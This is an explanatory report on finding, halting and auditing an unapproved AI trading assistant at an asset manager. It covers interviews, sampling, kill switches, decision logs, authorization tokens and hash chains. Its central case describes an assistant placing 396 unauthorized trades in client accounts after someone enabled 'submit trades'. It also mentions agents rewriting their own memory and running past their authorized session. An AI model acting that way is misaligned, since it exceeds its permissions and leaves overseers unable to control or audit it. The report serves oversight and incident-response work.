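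False alarms are a serious problem because so many people use AI at work. In Microsoft research, 71% of UK employees said they had used consumer AI tools for work without their employer's approval, and 51% said they still did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones. If the asset manager's employees used these tools at the same weekly rate, about 30 of the 60 would generate this traffic each week. Some of it would look relevant, since 22% of respondents had used the tools for finance-related tasks.

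The officer can narrow this down by looking for traffic at regular intervals. A person using a chatbot doesn't normally contact it every half hour, 17 times a day. Traffic at night or from a server that nobody sits at is also worth checking.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in September 2026 that security teams should not assume they are "seeing the full picture" and cannot hope to block every AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. TechRepublic's *UK's NCSC Publishes New Shadow IT Guidance* describes how scanners can find unknown machines on a network. Such scanners might find a computer under an analyst's desk, but not an agent in a supplier's data centre.

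Bills can reveal an agent if someone pays for the model separately. The finance department can search invoices, cloud accounts and employees' expense claims for model providers. Damle (2025), in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, warns that an agent stuck in a loop can run up a six-figure cloud bill. A working agent costs much less. If the assistant ran at all 1,071 refreshes in a 63-day trading quarter, the model would cost about 214 euros at 20 cents a run. Nobody would question that amount, and in this case the supplier's subscription includes it.

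### Scheduled jobs and triggers

Firms schedule many programs to run automatically, such as overnight backups and morning price downloads. The scheduling software usually shows when each program runs, where it is stored and which account it uses. An agent that runs every half hour could appear there, and the entry might name the person who created it.

But an agent can run without a schedule. The assistant starts when the risk report refreshes, so the officer has to look for triggers as well as scheduled times. The report's settings may list the programs it notifies after each refresh. That list is short and closely connected to the 90-second pattern, so it is a better place to look than the full schedule. It contains an address at the supplier, labelled "pilot".

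Jobs outside the firm's central systems are harder to find. Acciarri and Sullivan point out that business staff can build agents without the IT department knowing, using low-code tools, which let people connect programs without writing much code. An analyst could also run an agent in a cloud account opened for testing. The officer should therefore ask for the schedules in all such tools and accounts that the firm knows about, but this will miss any it doesn't know about.

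Most of the false alarms come from several harmless programs at the firm that also react to the risk report, including one that emails it to portfolio managers. To separate them from the agent, the officer checks which programs can write to the order system. Those that only read the report and send emails can be investigated later.

### Functions switched on in vendor software

The address leads to the supplier's software, where a settings page offers two choices for the assistant, "suggest trades" and "submit trades". The page's change history shows that someone at the firm selected "submit trades" in the last week of the pilot and that nobody changed it back.

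The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) recommends asking suppliers whether any feature can write to internal systems, send communications or trigger further actions. This is a better question than whether the product uses AI, because a supplier might call the assistant "smart rebalancing" and leave AI out of the description. Some products advertised as agents only summarize documents, and these cause most of the false alarms in this search.

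Settings pages can also be incomplete, because a supplier may switch on a function itself or change what an existing option does. The officer should ask for a dated list of every function with write access and compare it with the permissions in the firm's own systems. The firm can also test a risky function in an account with no money in it. If the software can place an order there, the supplier's assurance that it only gives advice is wrong.

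### Staff interviews

Interviews can provide information missing from the technical records, such as why someone wanted the assistant to submit trades. They may also be the only way to find an analyst who pastes holdings into a chatbot and types its answers into an order, because doing so leaves no unusual credential or scheduled job.

The NCSC's *Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance on technology that an organization doesn't know it has, says that people usually adopt such technology because they find the approved tools inadequate for getting their work done, and rarely with malicious intent. It recommends a no-blame approach, because colleagues who see someone punished will be less willing to admit to their own workarounds. That approach makes sense for a general search but is harder to apply once the firm suspects misconduct with clients' money, so the officer should promise fair treatment, but not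 immunity, to people who are open about what they did.

It is more useful to ask "Which of your trades do you not enter yourself?" and "What would stop working if we cancelled this software tomorrow?" than "Do you use an AI agent?" Someone may sincerely say no to the last question even if they use one.

A trader noticed the extra trades but thought the portfolio manager had placed them. The portfolio manager saw portfolios close to their targets and credited the trader with keeping them there. The analyst who ran the pilot had changed the setting to make the last week of testing more realistic, then moved to another team. All three could be telling the truth, but none of them alone could have told the officer that an agent was trading.

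Interviews miss agents set up by people who have left, who lie or who never understood what they had switched on. They also produce false alarms when staff describe an ordinary spreadsheet macro as AI. The officer should therefore check each answer against a credential, a setting or a trade. The officer should also copy the most important records before the interviews begin, in case someone panics and deletes them.

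### What a random sample would have found

Auditors often examine a sample instead of every trade. The assistant made 396 of the 9,600 fills, a share p of 4.125%. If an auditor picks n fills at random, the chance that at least one came from the assistant is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is 1 − 0.95875²⁵, or 65%, for 25 fills and 95% for 72.

These figures measure only the chance that an auditor picks one of the assistant's trades, so they are less reassuring than they look. The auditor might check that the price matches the broker's confirmation, that the client may hold the security, that the trade passed the compliance check and that it settled on time. The trade passes all of these tests. The approver field contains "automatic" instead of a name, as it does for the dividend trades.

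A sampled trade becomes evidence only if the auditor asks who decided to make it and on what grounds. A trader may answer that the system does it, so the auditor also has to ask which system, who owns it and which rule required this quantity. If the auditor pursues the question for only one in five of the assistant's trades in the sample, the effective share falls to 0.825%, and the chances of finding the assistant drop sharply.

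| Fills in the sample | Chance of including one of the assistant's trades | Chance of including one and asking who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 25 | 65% | 19% |
| 72 | 95% | 45% |
| 362 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Sampling is least likely to catch the assistant early on, when it has made few trades and finding it would be most useful. If it had made only 40 trades in its first quarter, a sample of 72 would have included at least one of them only 26% of the time, even with an auditor who always asked the right question. A full search finds 40 unexplained trades almost as easily as 396. A computer can match all 9,600 fills in seconds, so there is little reason to sample at this stage. Sampling is more useful for the 9,120 fills with a named approver, because someone has to question a person about each one.

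Auditors also often choose the largest trades. If the assistant's trades are small adjustments, a sample of the 72 largest may contain none of them.

### Preserving the evidence and withdrawing access

Once the officer knows that an unapproved agent is trading, the firm has to preserve the evidence and stop further trades at almost the same time. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is meant for security incidents such as break-ins. An abandoned pilot may not be a security incident, but the firm can't yet rule out a stolen credential, and most of the advice applies either way.

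NIST recommends collecting data in a way that preserves its integrity and origin, and recording what the investigators do. The firm copies the assistant's instructions, settings and memory, along with the credential's permissions, the order system's logs and the risk reports. It notes who made each copy and when, and calculates a digital fingerprint of each copy so that anyone can later check whether it has changed.

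Some evidence is disappearing while the officer works. The supplier logs the time of each request to the language model and the model's name, but not the text, and deletes entries after 30 days. On the last day of the quarter, this log covered 130 of the 396 fills. The firm should immediately ask the supplier in writing to suspend deletion, and should suspend any automatic deletion in its own systems.

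To stop the trading, the firm should disable the credential rather than delete it, since deletion may also remove its history. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some systems check permissions only at the start and keep relying on that result, so disabling the credential may not be enough. The firm should also block it at the order system and at every broker, cancel any delegated tokens and confirm that an order sent with the credential fails.

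With clients' money at stake, the firm could hardly justify letting the assistant make more unauthorized trades to learn how it works. NIST mentions a similar practice, redirecting an attacker into an isolated system to gather evidence, but warns that the delay can be dangerous and that the legal department should discuss it first. The firm could instead run a copy of the assistant with no access to real orders and record what it tries to do. That would show how it behaves now, although it may react differently when its orders are never filled.

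### An immediate stop and a half-finished hedge

Stopping an agent can leave a position exposed. Suppose the assistant has just bought 8 million euros' worth of US shares for a client whose mandate requires protection against changes in the dollar, and is selling dollar futures in several steps to hedge them. If the firm finds the assistant when it has hedged 3 million, stopping it would leave the other 5 million exposed to a fall in the dollar.

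The firm can estimate how much money a pause would put at risk. If the dollar's volatility against the euro is 8% a year, a typical movement over 20 minutes is about 0.06%, or 3,000 euros on the unhedged 5 million. Over a 16-hour night it is about 0.4%, or 21,000 euros. The client could gain as easily as lose, but the mandate doesn't allow the firm to take that risk.

If the firm lets the assistant finish, the assistant might buy another 8 million of shares when the report next refreshes, which will happen within half an hour. The firm would then have knowingly allowed the trade. If a trader can complete the hedge within 20 minutes, stopping the assistant immediately is clearly better.

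The decision is harder at night, or in a market that only a few employees know how to trade. The firm could then block all new purchases but temporarily allow sales of dollar futures up to 5 million euros, with a person releasing each order. This is slower than a complete stop and needs an order system that can enforce a narrow limit. A firm that has never tested this should not try it during an incident.

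An emergency stop can also cancel the wrong orders. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, notes that the rules for algorithmic trading require a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders. If the assistant's remaining futures orders are waiting in the market, the switch cancels those too but leaves the shares already bought. The trader should therefore have a list of open orders and positions before anyone uses the switch, or get one immediately afterwards.

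The trader decides what to finish by comparing the portfolio with the client's mandate, not by guessing what the assistant had planned. The mandate requires a full hedge, so the trader sells the remaining futures. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't automatically reverse all 396 trades. Some brought portfolios back to their proper targets, and undoing them would cost money and move those portfolios off target again.

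Somebody also needs the authority to order all this. NIST advises organizations to specify in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and notes that leadership may keep decisions about critical services for itself. At a small firm, the chief investment officer may be the obvious choice but may also have sponsored the pilot. Naming a deputy from outside the investment team avoids that conflict and means that stopping the agent doesn't depend on reaching one person. According to Reuters, some US banks have already set up internal teams to examine their systems after the OpenAI incidents.

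### Accounts, leadership and notices

The firm then has to find out whose money the assistant traded. A single broker fill may cover several clients, so the officer uses the firm's allocation records to divide the fills among accounts and confirms the result with the custodian. The 396 fills affected 14 of the 40 accounts.

The firm has to extend the search back to the day it issued the credential and forward to include every trade since the quarter ended. It should also look for other credentials issued to the same supplier and other copies of the assistant. NIST calls estimating the size of an incident one of the most challenging parts of the response, and warns that a superficial check can let the incident continue elsewhere without the organization's knowledge.

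The officer should tell leadership about the agent the same day, even with questions still open. A short written note can separate what the firm has confirmed (396 fills, one credential, 14 accounts and the time the trading stopped) from what it suspects. The note should go to the chief executive and to someone with no part in the pilot, because at AXA Rosenberg the people closest to the error kept it from the chief executive for five months.

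The firm next decides whom to notify. NIST recommends following the applicable laws, regulations and contracts, and having designated people contact the authorities. For each affected client, the firm checks whether the trades breached the mandate and what the contract requires. It should not wait to notify clients until it has calculated the final losses, which may take months with the month-by-month method from the AXA Rosenberg case. In a first notice, the firm can say that an unapproved system traded in the account, that it has stopped the system, and when the client will hear more.

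Clients who lost nothing deserve the same notice if the assistant traded in their accounts without authority. They may want to know that the firm lost control of who was trading, even if their portfolios gained. An early notice may contain mistakes and alarm clients whose trades turn out to be proper, so it is reasonable for the firm to wait a few days to confirm the list of accounts. Waiting until it knows whether the clients made money would be hard to defend.

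The firm may have to tell the regulator about more than the trades. If it reported a person or another algorithm as responsible for the assistant's decisions, it may have to correct those reports. Its lawyers also have to decide whether the event is a reportable technology incident. If the evidence points to theft or deliberate concealment, the firm may involve the police and should tell human resources before anyone confronts the suspect.

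### What the firm can and can't reconstruct

With the trading stopped and the records safe, the officer can work out how much of the assistant's activity is recoverable.

| Question | Best remaining source | What the firm can recover |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant trade, when and at what price? | Brokers and custodian | All of it |
| Which accounts did it affect? | Allocation records and custodian | All of them |
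| Which credential sent the orders? | Order system's logs | All 396 fills |
| Who allowed it to submit trades? | Change history and interviews | The analyst and the stated purpose |
| What did the risk report contain? | Saved reports, or old prices and holdings | Exact if saved, otherwise an estimate |
| Which language model did it use? | Supplier's 30-day log | Known for 130 fills at the end of the quarter |
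| What instructions did it have? | Current settings | Today's version; earlier ones are lost |
| What was in its memory at each trade? | None | Lost |
| Which reasons or alternatives did it generate? | None | Lost |

The firm can try to infer a rule from the trades. Suppose the officer suspects that the assistant sold shares whenever the report showed a portfolio's risk more than one percentage point above its target. The officer can develop the rule on trades from the first half of the quarter and test it on trades from the second half. If the rule predicts most of the later trades, the firm has a useful description of the assistant's behaviour and can estimate what it would have done in other accounts.

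The assistant traded shortly after 116 of the 1,071 refreshes, so the test must also check that a rule predicts no such trade after the other 955. A rule that predicts all 116 but also predicts trades after another 300 refreshes describes the assistant's behavior poorly. Even a nearly perfect rule would not prove what caused a particular trade, because two different rules can lead to the same sales.

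Running the assistant again won't recover the lost reasons either, because the firm no longer has the old prompts or memory. The firm can test how today's assistant responds to an old risk report, which is useful for deciding whether the product is safe but provides little evidence about the reasons for one sale in July.

Decisions not to trade are the hardest to recover. For most of the 955 refreshes that weren't soon followed by a trade, the firm can't tell whether the assistant examined the portfolios and left them alone or failed to run. The supplier's log shows which happened, but only for the last 30 days. If a client complains that the firm should have sold shares before a fall in July, the custodian can confirm that the firm didn't sell, but nobody can establish whether the assistant considered selling.

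## Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

The firm could have answered that client only if it had logged every refresh of the risk report, including the 955 that were not followed by a trade. An entry such as "10:30, checked 40 portfolios, proposed nothing" takes up almost no space and lets a reader tell a decision to wait from a failure to run.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends such logs for agents in general. Its companion report on managing agents lists auditability among ten principles. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define an agent as auditable if authorized people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions during and after its work. Developers should log the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

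### One sale, field by field

Suppose the firm has shut down the supplier's assistant and approved a new agent for one client, whose portfolio of 100 million euros stands at 66/34. The agent may only restore the 60% share target, cannot approve its own trades and may sell at most 7 million euros of shares a week. When the risk report refreshes at 10:00, the agent proposes selling 6 million euros of a share fund that costs 100 euros a unit. A complete decision record could look like this:

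| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number and trigger | Record 212, 10:00 refresh of the risk report | Log server |
| Inputs | Copies of the report and prices, as of 09:59 and received at 10:00 | Data store |
| Memory | "Client prefers to trade before noon", saved on 2 November from an email | Agent (text); memory store (date and origin) |
| Model and configuration | Model version, settings and a fingerprint of the prompt | Gateway that forwards requests to the model |
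| Tool calls | Read holdings, read prices, propose trade, each with its result | Same gateway |
| Stated reason | "Shares are six points above target"; rejected selling over three days | Agent |
| Proposal | Sell 60,000 units today for at least 99.50 euros each | Agent (content); control software (stored copy) |
| Mandate check | Passed under policy version 14; share weight after the sale is 60%; 6 of 7 million used this week | Control software |
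| Approval | Portfolio manager, 10:06, after four minutes with the report open | Order management system |
| Token and order | Token 88, valid until 11:00; order 5531 | Control software; order management system |
| Fill | 60,000 units at an average of 99.90 euros | Broker |
| Settlement | Holding down by 60,000 units | Custodian |

The agent supplies the stated reason, the text in its memory and the content of the proposal. Only the stated reason has to be taken on trust. The proposal is reliable evidence of what the agent asked for, because the control software keeps a copy that the agent can't edit. Memory is less secure because the agent can rewrite it, so the memory store has to keep every earlier version. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite afterwards as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

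The record also has to connect its fields, which Ren and colleagues do with typed links. A stored belief is "derived from" an input, an order "uses" the belief as context, and a broker's confirmation "validates" the fill. A label on each link shows whether software observed it, the agent declared it or somebody inferred it. In this record, the gateway can observe that the prompt contained the sentence about trading before noon, but whether the sentence affected the decision can at best be inferred.

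The links are most useful when an input turns out to be wrong. If the email about trading before noon came from a different client, the officer can follow the links from the email's memory entry to every order whose prompt contained it. In the survey's invented Nvidia case, following the links identifies the two purchases that relied on the false headline and excludes an unrelated bond trade made between them. Without links, a reviewer would have to reconsider every trade since the error.

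### What standard logging tools leave out

Firms can base part of their logging on OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a timed entry called a span, and its conventions for generative AI define spans for agents and their tool calls. These conventions were still in development in 2026. Ren and colleagues point out that the conventions have no fields for financial details, such as an input's as-of time or the purpose of an order.

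The as-of time is the moment that a piece of data describes, which can be much earlier than when an agent reads it. A span might show that the agent requested a price at 10:00:03 and received a price of 100 euros 0.2 seconds later. If that was yesterday's closing price, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored a fall this morning that it had never seen. A span for the order also lacks standard fields for the mandate check and the approval.

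A firm can add its own fields, but its supplier may add different ones, and someone then has to translate between them. In A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, Yiannis Antoniou, who runs an AI consultancy, says he expects extensions to OpenTelemetry to bring more standardization. No supervisory text in the survey by Ren and colleagues prescribes a record format for agents.

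Where the software does its logging also matters. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) argues that developers of agent frameworks add logging inconsistently, one function at a time. Yu proposes wrapping a standard logging step around every action, so that the system writes one entry before the action and another after it or when it fails. If a program crashes after sending an order but before receiving a reply, the firm still has the first entry as a record that it tried to trade.

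None of this helps with an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, as the old assistant did. In that case, the firm needs a contract that requires the supplier to hand over the prompts, model versions and tool calls, preferably on the same day rather than within 30 days of a request.

### Tying an order to its authority

The mandate check and the token in the record follow a design by Gong and colleagues, who separate the agent's proposal from the authority to trade. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the agent can only propose a typed intent, and separate software decides whether to release the trade. For the sale of 60,000 units, the steps could be:

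1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields for the account, security, direction, quantity, lowest price and expiry time. Software can check these fields, whereas it can't reliably check a sentence such as "reduce shares somewhat".
2. Control software that contains no language model checks the agent's identity, the client's mandate, the version of the policy in force and any approvals the trade needs.
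3. If everything is in order, the control software issues a token that is valid once, for exactly this trade.
4. The order management system compares the order with the token, sends the order only if they match, and marks the token as used.
5. The system stores the numbers of the intent, token and order together. The broker's confirmation carries the order number, which links each fill to the rest.

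A reviewer can trace any fill back to order 5531, token 88, the mandate check and the portfolio manager's approval. A fill that can't be traced to a token must have come by another route. The token is much stronger evidence than a trader's identifier on an order ticket, because the token exists only if the check took place.

Recording the policy version keeps the firm from judging old trades by new rules. If the client lowers the share target to 55% at noon, the 10:06 approval was still correct, and the record shows which rule applied. The software also has to count unused tokens towards the weekly limit until they expire. Suppose the agent receives a token for 6 million euros and, before using it, proposes another sale of 5 million. If the software counts only completed sales, it will approve both and let the agent sell 11 million.

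The design allowed all eight valid trades in its authors' tests, which they present as evidence only about the mechanism. The design doesn't cover reasoning, so an agent with a permitted range of 50% to 70% and no weekly limit could pass every check without a reliable explanation of why it chose 55%.

Credentials need a similar link to a person. Like the Australian Signals Directorate, Bengio and colleagues recommend expiry dates and proof of who authorized an agent and for what. They add that an agent shouldn't be able to pass on its credentials, and that organizations should decide in advance what happens if an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorized it ends.

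### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A complete record is of little use if somebody can change it without being detected. Protections include the change history that US brokers may keep under Rule 17a-4 and hash chains. Bengio and colleagues cite an IBM framework that ties every action of an agent to a cryptographic chain of evidence.

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

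h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is record i, h_i is its fingerprint and h_(i-1) is the fingerprint of the previous record. Changing one record therefore changes its fingerprint and all later ones.

For example, a toy function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds 11 times the new record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0 and contains three records of the earlier 11 million euro sale: the share weight in per cent (66), the proposed sale in millions (11) and the amount sold in millions (11). Somebody later changes the proposal to 6, so that the agent seems to have asked for the right amount.

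| Record | Original | Fingerprint | After the change | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share weight | 66 | 726 | 66 | 726 |
| 2. Proposed sale | 11 | 983 | 6 | 928 |
| 3. Amount sold | 11 | 492 | 11 | 457 |

For the second record, 37 × 726 + 11 × 11 is 26,983, which gives the fingerprint 983. With the changed proposal, the sum is 26,928. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 928 where the log has 983, so the change must be in record 2. It would be easy to find a different record with the same fingerprint using this toy function, so real logs use cryptographic functions, which are designed to make that infeasible.

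A person who controls the whole log can also replace all the later fingerprints. The altered chain then ends in 457 and is consistent. The firm can detect this by sending the latest fingerprint and the number of records to someone outside the firm every evening. If its auditor has "3 records, 492" on file, the new ending doesn't match. The number of records matters because somebody could also delete the last record, and the remaining chain of 726 and 983 would pass a recalculation.

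The chain can't reveal a trade that nobody logged. If the agent sells another 5 million euros through a different login, no fourth record exists and the chain still ends in 492. Suppose the asset manager had kept chained decision records last quarter for everything except the assistant's trades. The log would have covered 9,204 fills, and an auditor who tested only the chain would have found no fault. Comparing the log with the brokers' statements, which contained 9,600 fills, would have shown that the assistant's 396 were missing.

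The firm should compare individual fill numbers as well as totals, because one duplicate record and one missing record leave the total unchanged. It also needs statements from every broker and venue it trades through. A very large bank failed to make that comparison for years.

### JPMorgan's unmonitored orders

Banks feed their own and their clients' orders into surveillance software, which looks for signs of market manipulation. In June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that some of this data had never reached its surveillance systems. A global review found gaps on at least 30 trading venues, according to *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) by the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets.

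The regulators did not name the venues. Most of the missing orders came from one US futures exchange, which the CFTC calls DCM-1, and certain foreign exchanges open to US customers. On DCM-1, JPMorgan failed to monitor billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021, more than 99% of the total. The bank said these came largely from three big algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets clients trade on an exchange through a bank's membership.

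Some gaps went back to at least 2014, and the bank said it had closed them all by 2023. The 30 venues were not all missing the whole time. BankersOnline's *Fed fines JPMorgan Chase & Co. $98.2M for inadequate monitoring* (2024) quotes the Federal Reserve's finding that the bank failed "at various points in time" during those years. In its own case, the OCC said the deficiencies went back to at least 2019.

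The bank ran a quarterly reconciliation to check whether some of its surveillance data were complete. It excluded data that came directly from exchanges because staff assumed this "golden source" did not need testing. The exchange's data may well have been accurate, but the bank had not set up its systems to take in all of it. A firm could make the same mistake with an agent's log by trusting the gateway that writes it without checking whether every order passes through that gateway.

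In September 2020, nine months before the discovery, JPMorgan settled an earlier case about manipulative orders and told the CFTC in the settlement that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not yet know about the gaps. It may have been right about which exchanges were connected, but a list of connected exchanges doesn't show what share of each exchange's orders the systems receive.

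Three regulators imposed penalties in 2024:

| Regulator | Penalty | Payable after offsets |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $250 million | $250 million |
| Federal Reserve | $98.2 million | $98.2 million |
| CFTC | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total | $548.2 million | $448.2 million |

The first amount comes from the OCC's *Consent Order* on the penalty and the second from the Federal Reserve Board (2024). The CFTC (2024) reduced its own penalty by $100 million to account for the other two. In the CFTC case, JPMorgan admitted the facts about the size and causes of the gaps, but it neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

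The remedies in another OCC *Consent Order* are much like what the asset manager needs. The order required complete inventories of venues, a version-controlled record of how the bank had configured each data feed, automated reconciliation of orders and trades, and a search through past activity for misconduct the bank had missed. The bank could not connect to any new venue until the OCC agreed. The OCC ended this order on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

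The case differs from that of an unrecorded agent because the exchanges had records of the orders, the clients knew what they were doing, and the regulators did not report that anyone had used the gaps to manipulate a market. It is good evidence, though, that a well-funded surveillance department can miss nearly all the activity on a venue for seven years if nobody compares what it receives with what the venue sent.

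### When four alerts would have fired

Comparisons like this work best if a program runs them every day and alerts a named person to any problem. Four alerts would cover most of the failures described so far, but they would have performed very differently on the supplier's assistant.

| Alert | When it would have fired at the asset manager |
|---|---|
| A fill has no decision record or named approver | On the evening of the assistant's first trade |
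| A credential has no current owner | When the analyst changed teams |
| The model version differs from the approved one | Never |
| A sequence number is missing | Never |

The first alert is the most valuable because it depends only on the broker's list of fills and the firm's own records. It would have fired months before the October search. It would also have raised false alarms for the quarter's 24 clerical errors, but one person can easily handle about two a week. The programs that reinvest dividends and convert currencies would add another 60 false alarms unless they wrote simple decision records of their own.

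The credential alert would have come later, if at all. The analyst who ran the pilot stayed at the firm, so a program that checks only for departed owners would have missed the problem. The program needs to check whether the owner still has the role for which the firm issued the credential. An end date on the credential would have triggered the alert when the pilot ended.

The model alert needs an approved version to compare with, and the firm had not approved one. The firm also could not see the requests to the model, because the supplier made them. The alert is more useful for the new agent, whose requests pass through the firm's gateway. It would fire on the first request to an unapproved version. The firm should include the agent's other settings in the comparison. An alert on the supplier's settings page would have fired when the analyst selected "submit trades", before the assistant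 placed any orders.

A gap in the sequence numbers shows that somebody deleted a record or the log server lost one. The assistant never wrote to the firm's log, so it couldn't leave a gap. The new agent should produce 17 entries each trading day, one per refresh. If only 16 arrive, either the agent failed to run once or an entry was lost, and the officer can find out which on the same day.

### Storage, secrets and lawsuits

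An agent that makes a decision every half hour needs little storage. If each entry takes up two megabytes, including a copy of the risk report, it will produce about 2 gigabytes a quarter and 43 in five years, which fits on a memory stick. An agent that decides once a second would fill about 61 gigabytes a day, and a bank with 500 of them would need about 31 terabytes a day. The bank could reduce this by storing each shared input once and putting only its fingerprint in the individual records.

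Logging also slows an agent down, as Yu acknowledges, although a delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference to a half-hourly decision. A log server outage is more serious. The safest rule is for the control software to issue a token only after writing a record, but an outage then stops all the agent's trading, possibly halfway through a hedge. The firm therefore needs someone who can complete urgent trades by hand and record them.

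The logs will contain client names, holdings and planned trades, which makes them attractive to thieves and dishonest employees. A-Team Insight says such logs need masking, access controls and rules on how long to keep them. But nobody can rerun a decision if the holdings are masked. The firm could keep a masked copy for daily reading and a full, encrypted copy that two people must unlock together.

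A client may also have a legal right to ask the firm to delete personal data, but deleting a record would break the hash chain. The firm can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only the file's hash in the chain. It can then delete the file without changing the chain.

Lawyers may worry most about the stored reasoning. If the agent writes "this sale may breach the mandate, but the loss would be worse" and the client later sues, the client's lawyers can ask for the log. The sentence will look like an admission, even though the experiments on trading agents give little reason to believe that such text shows why the agent acted. The firm may also struggle to claim it didn't know, because the warning was in its own files from the start.

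A firm could store none of an agent's reasoning, or delete it after a month. That would remove some text that could damage the firm, but also text that could help it or lead an investigator to the cause of a problem. Deleting text once a lawsuit is likely can also bring penalties. For trades with clients' money, it seems better to keep the reasoning as long as the order records and label it clearly as the agent's unverified account. The argument for deletion is stronger when an agent only drafts research notes.

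Keeping these logs is wasteful if nobody reads them. A person who spent five minutes on each of the new agent's 17 daily entries would need almost an hour and a half a day, mostly to confirm that nothing had happened. Ren and colleagues propose having a second AI agent sort the records and draft findings for a human auditor. The second agent would be unable to change the records, would run on a different family of models from the trading agent, and would cite a record for every finding. Ordinary software would do the reconciliation and the reruns. Nobody has yet tested this design, and auditors might start approving the drafts without opening the records.

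A firm can also use the logs to see when an agent's job has changed. Ren and colleagues suggest basing the agent's risk rating on what it actually does, including the tools it calls, the size of its orders and how often people override it. If the agent starts reading news or trading every day, the firm can review it again without waiting for the annual inventory check.

The firm can also test the people who read its logs, since they may ignore even a timely warning, as staff did at Knight Capital. Once a quarter, someone outside the investment team could place a small trade without a decision record, in an account that holds the firm's own money, and time how long it takes anyone to ask about it. If nobody asks within a week, the firm knows that its most important alert isn't working.
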